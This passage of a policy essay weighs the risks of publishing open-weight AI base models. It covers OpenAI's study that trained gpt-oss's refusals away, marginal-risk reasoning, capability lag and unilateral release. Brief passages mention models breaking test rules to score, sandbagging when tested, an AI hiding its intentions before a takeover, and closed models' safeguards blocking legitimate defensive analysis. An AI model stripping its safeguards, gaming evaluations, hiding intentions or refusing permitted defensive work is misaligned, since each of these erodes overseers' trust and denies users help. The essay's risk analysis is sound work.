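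They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good tools for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then used OpenAI's best internal training methods, which real attackers wouldn't have, and trained the model in two ways:

- To remove its refusals, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities survived.
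- To increase its abilities, they trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking puzzles with a command line.

OpenAI tested whether the resulting model reached "High" capability, the label it gave GPT-5 in biology as a precaution, and whether it was better than the open models already available to download. For the first question, the researchers compared it with OpenAI's o3 with its refusals removed, because the company had already judged o3 to be below High. For the second, they compared it with DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

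The table gives the results of OpenAI's four biology tests after the harmful training.

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that papers seldom spell out, in multiple-choice form | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
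| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out what went wrong in procedures that are not online | Worse | Clearly better, even before the harmful training |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the harmful version of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

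TroubleshootingBench is the most informative of these, because a model can't have memorised the answers. Biologists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had carried out, choosing or changing them so that no copy existed online, and then wrote questions about what would happen if a step went wrong. Twelve other experts answered a sample. gpt-oss was still worse than the experts at finding faults in procedures generally, even after OpenAI had trained it to do that. It beat them on the long written answers, but they scored only about 20% and an AI did the marking, so that result may reflect thorough writing as much as knowledge.

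OpenAI wrote in the model card that its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such evidence, had concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking even after this treatment. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. They accepted that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public, and OpenAI published it.

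The comparison with other open models probably overestimates what gpt-oss added. The researchers did not have the capacity to give DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models the same harmful training, so they compared a specially trained gpt-oss with unmodified rivals. A bigger reservation is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision on a model that it wanted to release. Publishing the method at least lets outsiders criticise it, and few other developers have done as much.

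### Why the hacking result aged badly

The study's hacking results were even more reassuring than its biology results. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 security puzzles and gave it a browser, but its score on professional-level puzzles barely changed. Without hints, neither the trained model nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network exercises. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them at least once. They noted that someone searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

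They also explained why the training had done so little. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses: the model managed its time badly, misused its tools, ignored hints or gave up too early. It had already been trained extensively in these areas, so a little more practice on security puzzles could not fix these weaknesses.

A year later developers had fixed much of this. GLM-5.3 could work for a day or two on a browser exploit, and Z.ai reached that point through post-training alone. The OpenAI researchers had correctly identified what limited gpt-oss, but their study could not have predicted how soon better training would remove those limits. They wrote in August 2025 that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in hacking, but that is no longer a reliable description of open-weight models.

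The conclusion may well still hold for gpt-oss itself, since it is a much smaller model than GLM-5.3 or V4 Pro. But the study shows that a worst-case test of hacking ability can be out of date within a year.

### From written answers to a laboratory

OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but no novices took part in the biology tests that the company used to judge gpt-oss. The tests compared a model's written answers with those of experts. A novice might misunderstand a correct answer, fail to notice a wrong one, or lack the necessary equipment and manual skill. But a model that scores below the experts might still help a novice a great deal by answering repeated questions.

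A randomised trial comes closer to measuring what the threshold describes. Researchers recruit people without laboratory training and randomly assign them to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same harmless task, which needs similar skills to the dangerous work. The difference between their success rates estimates u, the added chance of success in the earlier calculation of expected attacks. Random assignment makes it likely that the groups are otherwise alike and that the model explains the difference.

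Such trials need a lot of people when success is rare. Suppose that 5% of novices can finish a hard task with the internet alone and that the model doubles this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 430 people in each group. A trial with 50 or 100 people in each group could easily miss it. Finding no significant difference in a trial that small would rule out a dramatic effect, but a moderate one would still be quite possible.

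Trials also become outdated quickly because they require weeks of laboratory work, during which developers release new models. As a result, they underestimate the danger of current models. The volunteers follow safety rules and work limited hours, whereas a real attacker might have years, money and accomplices. A harmless stand-in task also leaves out having to obtain dangerous materials without attracting attention, so a trial may overestimate what an amateur could achieve.

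Stronger models have made written tests less useful too. Zhang (2026) noted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the best models of August 2025 were within five points of human experts on the tacit-knowledge test. A test that every good model passes can no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that ruling out the next level might soon be "difficult or impossible".

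That admission means that the available tests could no longer rule out Opus 4.6 helping such a programme, not that the model could do so. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons that month that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A careful test can still provide evidence that a model is less likely to be dangerous, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss in biology, but the developer then has to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

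### What a valid test of a base model would need

A low score from a raw base model is uninformative, so testers first have to turn it into a capable finished model, and their method will largely determine the result.

OpenAI's study is a starting point, but it doesn't carry over directly to a base model. Its hypothetical attacker began with a finished gpt-oss that had already been through OpenAI's reinforcement learning, and only had to redirect it. Someone who downloads a raw base model doesn't get that earlier training. Zhang argues that testers should state in advance which attackers they are worried about, and proposes describing them by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testers of a base model should probably assume that an attacker could use a finished version published in good faith by a skilled, well-funded AI company.

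A developer that has already built a product on the base can skip most of this work by testing the finished model without its refusals or outer filters. That shows what the base can become with the developer's own post-training. CAISI and UK AISI test the American models in almost this way, so their results are a reasonable guide to what the private base models underneath could become. If competent outsiders could match the developers' post-training, publishing one of those bases would eventually give everyone a model that gets to about step 28 of 32 on the simulated network. Outsiders might fall short of that for some time, or pass it later with methods that don't exist yet.

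If a base model's training data was filtered, testers should also try to undo the filter's effect. Wallace and colleagues report that they never trained gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had removed. Since undoing a filter can take few resources, a test that leaves it in place does not measure the model a determined attacker would make.

The comparison with existing models needs the same care. Let S(B, R) be the score of a finished model made from base B with post-training recipe R. A tester who compares two finished products from different companies gets

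S(B₁, R₁) − S(B₂, R₂),

in which the bases and the recipes are mixed together. To learn what publishing the new base would add, the tester has to use one recipe on both and calculate

S(B₁, R) − S(B₂, R),

where B₂ is the strongest base already public, such as V4-Pro-Base. Applying a full recipe to a model with 1.6 trillion weights costs a good deal, which is presumably one reason that nobody has made this a routine requirement. A second recipe would be worth trying if the budget allowed, because one base may respond better than another to a particular kind of training.

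The Firefox and Chrome results suggest testing a model on several targets, including software newer than its training data, so that it can't rely on memory. In network tests, testers should include working defenders and count how often the model gets caught. They should read the model's reasoning as well as its score, because GLM-5.3 sometimes reached the right answer by breaking the rules of the test.

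A finished model may recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Training it by reward on similar tasks, as OpenAI did, should reduce this problem because a model that underperforms earns less reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will show its full ability.

Even a test that met all these conditions would go out of date as post-training improved. The tests by CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Epoch AI all came after GLM-5.3's release, too late to influence Z.ai's decision to publish, but they helped defenders, as Mozilla's repair of Firefox shows. Repeating the tests on a published base model every few months, with any new methods, would give software companies and health authorities a similar warning. This would cost much less than pretraining, and any government with enough chips could do it without the developer's help.

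## What one more release adds when similar weights are public

Anyone can already download V4-Pro-Base, so publishing another base model of similar strength may add very little danger. The added danger may be large if the new model is much stronger. It depends on what people could do without the new model and on how soon someone else would publish an equally strong one.

### A comparison of two worlds

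Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. They asked how much an open model adds to the risk that people already face from closed models and from older technology such as web search. In symbols,

M = R(published) − R(withheld),

where R is the expected harm, first in a world where the developer publishes the weights and then in an otherwise identical world where it doesn't. The word "marginal" misled some readers. On AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter that Kapoor co-writes, the researchers explained that they meant risk compared with the alternatives, and did not mean that the risk was small.

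They set out six steps for estimating M:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Work out how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

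Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, so those six could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk. In their own analysis of two threats, they found that open image models had clearly made it easier to produce fake sexual pictures of real people, because amateurs could use versions that others had fine-tuned. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, since attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too.

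The finding about software flaws dates from early 2024 and relied on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Since then, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, has built working exploits for Firefox. The method has held up better, but Kapoor and colleagues warned that it cannot settle a release decision alone, because it leaves out unforeseen risks and the benefits of publishing.

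### Many small additions

How much a release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. A "pre-AI" baseline includes only the technology people had before modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of AI developers' safety policies, found that companies don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

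With a post-AI baseline, every release can look nearly harmless while the total danger grows. If each new open model raises expected harm by 10% over the one before, ten developers in turn could each truthfully report a small increase, but expected harm would end up about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) its starting level.

A commenter in the forum thread *marginal risk is bs* made a similar point with an invented race to build superintelligent AI. The commenter's figures fit a race in which each developer has an 80% chance of succeeding, and any success has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe. One developer alone creates a 72% chance of catastrophe, two create 86.4% and three create 89.3%. Each of the three could justify continuing on the grounds that it adds less than three percentage points, but the chance would fall to zero if all three stopped.

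Some companies have built this reasoning into their rules. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these rules let them weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general. But if every company adopted such a rule, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

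A company deciding whether to release a single model should use the post-AI baseline, because people who have downloaded V4-Pro-Base will still have it even if the company keeps its own weights private. A government writing a rule for all future releases should add up the risk from all of them, because its rule can affect them all. Health authorities also need the total, since they have to prepare for an attack whichever model made it possible.

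### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match a new closed model. Evaluators usually estimate it by testing an open model, finding an earlier closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between their release dates.

UK AISI used this method for the hacking comparison it published in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from some a data analyst might solve to others that require ten years' experience in security. On these tasks GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer simulated attacks it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave the simulated attacks less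 weight because it had only a few networks to run them on.

Other estimates mostly fall in a similar range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate for hacking. For GLM-5.2, CAISI named the closed models with similar abilities, and the table gives the time between their releases and GLM-5.2's.

| Evaluator | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
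| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and reports that open models trailed by about eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. The private-test figures are probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

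Chance also affects these estimates. Epoch AI's four-month figure corresponds to eight points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but its uncertainty range for a single model is often more than ten points wide. The open model Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. An average over several models is more reliable than any one comparison, but none of these figures is accurate to the month.

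The lag doesn't seem to be shrinking everywhere. UK AISI saw it narrow in hacking, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the general lag had grown slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months.

All these figures describe finished models. The lag between base models could well be longer, because some of the catching up has evidently come from post-training. Z.ai, for example, made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 without changing the base model.

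### Two new base models

If a company published a base model about as strong as GPT-5's, anyone able to misuse it could already use V4-Pro-Base instead, or download GLM-5.3, which is already post-trained. The marginal risk is close to zero unless the new model differs in a way that general test scores don't show, for example if it contains much more virology knowledge.

The new model might also be smaller than those already public. Concordia AI and Z.ai's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and expertise that well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk. A GPT-5-level base model that ran on a single graphics card would remove much of that obstacle, so a developer should compare hardware requirements as well as abilities.

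The added benefit of such a release is modest too. Researchers would get a second family of models to compare with DeepSeek's, and customers who distrust Chinese models would get an alternative.

The base beneath one of the strongest closed models of late 2026 has no public equivalent. Let L be the number of months until somebody publishes an equally capable model, m the number of months outsiders need to turn the base into a good finished model, and h the expected harm per month once attackers have that model. If m is shorter than L, publishing the base now adds roughly

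M = h(L − m).

If L is six months and m is two, attackers get the model four months sooner. At the invented rate used earlier, one extra successful attack every ten years, the expected number of extra attacks is 0.1 × 4/12, or about 0.03. If nobody else ever published an equivalent, the release would cause one extra attack per decade for as long as the model stayed dangerous.

Withholding one model therefore gains about one lag of time, or less if outsiders would be slow to post-train it. A developer that withholds every new model repeats this gain each time, keeping the public versions several months behind. The formula may also understate the danger of publishing early, because h is probably highest in the first months, before defenders have prepared.

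During the months of delay, users can usually rent the finished model but cannot own a copy. This difference matters a great deal to an interpretability researcher and very little to most office workers.

L also depends on what open-model developers decide. If more of them became as cautious as Z.ai was with GLM-5.3, public models would take longer to match a withheld base, so withholding it would achieve more.

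### What defenders could do with the time

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. They can use these models to search their own software for flaws some months before attackers have unrestricted access to similar ones.

Software companies can also deliver fixes faster. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits depended on the delay between the publication of corrected code and the update reaching users. A company could use a few months to shorten that delay, mostly by changing its procedures.

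Other organisations will struggle to move so quickly. Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast.

Keeping weights private to give defenders a head start is useful only if they can get help from the closed model. When Hugging Face asked closed models to analyse a real attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. A developer that keeps its weights private for this reason should give vetted defenders access with fewer refusals from the first day.

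Defences in biology take years to build, but companies that sell synthetic DNA might at least use a few months to tighten their checks on orders.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

If several companies can publish a base model of a certain strength, it takes only one of them to make such a model public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this leads to too many harmful releases even if every company cares only about the common good.

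Suppose that publishing a particular model would on balance harm society, so that its true value is negative. Each of N developers estimates the value with some random error and publishes if its estimate is positive. If p is the chance that any one developer makes this mistake, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If the true value of publishing is −1 and developers' estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, each developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging that publishing is beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards publishing, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

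Real developers also have commercial motives, which push some towards publishing and others away from it. Their mistakes are probably correlated, because they read the same research and run similar tests, and this correlation weakens the effect. Otherwise their situation is much like the one in the model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that each developer decides whether to release based solely on its own judgement, without shared standards.

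A developer that knows about the problem can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate of the benefit before it publishes. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, two developers should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1. Developers could also agree to follow a joint decision. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. National laws don't solve the problem between countries, because the country most in favor of publication can still allow it.

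The opposite problem arises when any one member of a group can block an initiative. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group will miss out on things worth doing. A licensing system in which five agencies each had a veto would probably stop too many models.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to count against their argument, since people who defied their contemporaries have often done good. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They suggest that people may simply remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, emphasizes their admission.

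Another of their cases is a closer match for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. His neighbours could not undo his decision, just as no one can undo the publication of weights.

None of this gives a developer much reason to withhold a base model once someone else has released the weights of an equivalent one.

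### Whether restraint hands the field to China

If one capable developer is willing to publish its weights, the others can only delay the release of similar weights by withholding theirs. Supporters of American open weights say such developers already exist in China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that banning open weights in the United States would make the world less safe, because other countries would keep adopting Chinese models that may be more dangerous. American closed models, which often cost more and give customers less control, couldn't replace them.

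Krikorian adds that a closed developer can cut off only its own customers. Most of the companies that publish frontier-class weights are beyond the U.S. government's reach, and the criminals Amodei worries about can use those companies' models.

Michael Horowitz argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the more important contest is over whose AI the world adopts. Horowitz thinks cheap, open, second-best models have a big advantage in that contest, particularly in poorer countries.

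These are good reasons to publish American models about as strong as the best Chinese ones, but much weaker reasons to publish stronger ones. A model that matches what is already public would give customers an alternative and add little risk, as with the GPT-5-level base. A model half a year ahead would add a real risk, and might not win many more customers if Horowitz is right that they mainly want something cheap, open and good enough.

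Hedlin also expects American researchers to develop safeguards that users can't easily remove. The experiments on filtered training data give little support for this yet.

Hedlin's point about diplomacy is more convincing. If the US and China both publish frontier models, a safety agreement restricts both. A proposal from a country that has published none could look like an attempt to cripple its rival's industry. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers of open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. The scheme doesn't require the performance standard to be higher than what Chinese developers' published models already achieve.

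### Waiting for a first, smaller disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in August 2026 against trying to restrict open weights yet, partly for political reasons. In his view, people resist sacrifices to prevent a disaster they have never seen, then overreact once a small one has happened. Because AI safety campaigners have limited influence, he thinks they should use it in advance only on dangers where acting after the first disaster would be too late.

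Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI could come without warning, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Criminals using open models to hack might cause billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

The argument about bioterrorism depends on most attackers being incompetent. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Alexander expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign would be something like an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one, after which governments would panic and clamp down.

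Alexander concedes an important objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts occur at random at an average rate of r per year, and the interval lasts T years, the chance of getting no warning is

e^(−rT).

With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, the chance of no warning is 61%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention. If AI tripled the number of attempts, that chance would fall to 22%. These rates are invented, but they suggest Alexander's reply reduces the problem without removing it.

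Warning signs of misuse could also be hard to recognise. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. If an attacker used downloaded weights instead, investigators might never learn that AI was involved.

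Even a quick ban would apply only to later releases, so waiting to impose one is reasonable only while the harm the strongest public model can do is limited. This policy doesn't justify publishing a base model far more capable than those already public, because the first disaster could then be a large one.

Black October, the wave of serious software flaws, was a partial test of the prediction about hacking. By November the US government had not restricted open weights, though the damage may have been too small to provoke the reaction Alexander expects.

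### Whether a published frontier base would speed up rivals

A published frontier base would save a rival developer from pretraining its own, but the amount of computing this saves varies widely. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5. It estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about a tenth as many, to train Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5. A published base would have saved Moonshot a great deal of computing if it had wanted to match OpenAI's training, but it came close to GPT-5's score without such a base or that much computing.

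That comparison may make Moonshot look more capable than it is. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. A rival that depends on distillation has to wait for the stronger model to appear, but with the base model's weights it could start work at once.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he feared that anyone with the model could become a frontier laboratory. He now thinks that people with the weights can use a model but not improve on it. This is roughly true of pretraining the next generation of models but too strong for the current one, since Anysphere and Z.ai both made large improvements, or at least new products, by post-training existing base models.

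Scarce computing power limits what a rival could do with the released weights. Chris McGuire, also writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, reported in April that DeepSeek lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. Such a company could hardly serve a larger American model to millions of people. It would also need chips for post-training, which at some laboratories now takes as much computing as pretraining. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity.

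But a shortage of chips also makes a free base more valuable. A laboratory that divides its computing power equally between pretraining and post-training could do twice as much post-training if someone else supplied the base. A military or a security service might need only a few thousand copies of the resulting model, so a lack of chips for serving the public would hardly matter. The shortage therefore does more to protect American companies' market share than to reduce the threat from hostile states.

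Publication would also shorten the top developers' lead, which is the time a cautious developer can spend on extra safety work without falling behind. McGuire estimated the American lead over China at about seven months and thought it might be growing, because American companies use their own AI to speed up development. If so, publishing a future model's base would give away a larger lead than publishing one today.

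A strong free base model should speed up the whole field by letting more groups work near the frontier. It may also make investors less willing to fund companies that would have to compete with it, as Altman hoped in 2022 when he suggested releasing a model before Stability did. A developer of a frontier base model would have to guess whether releasing it would speed up or slow down the field overall.
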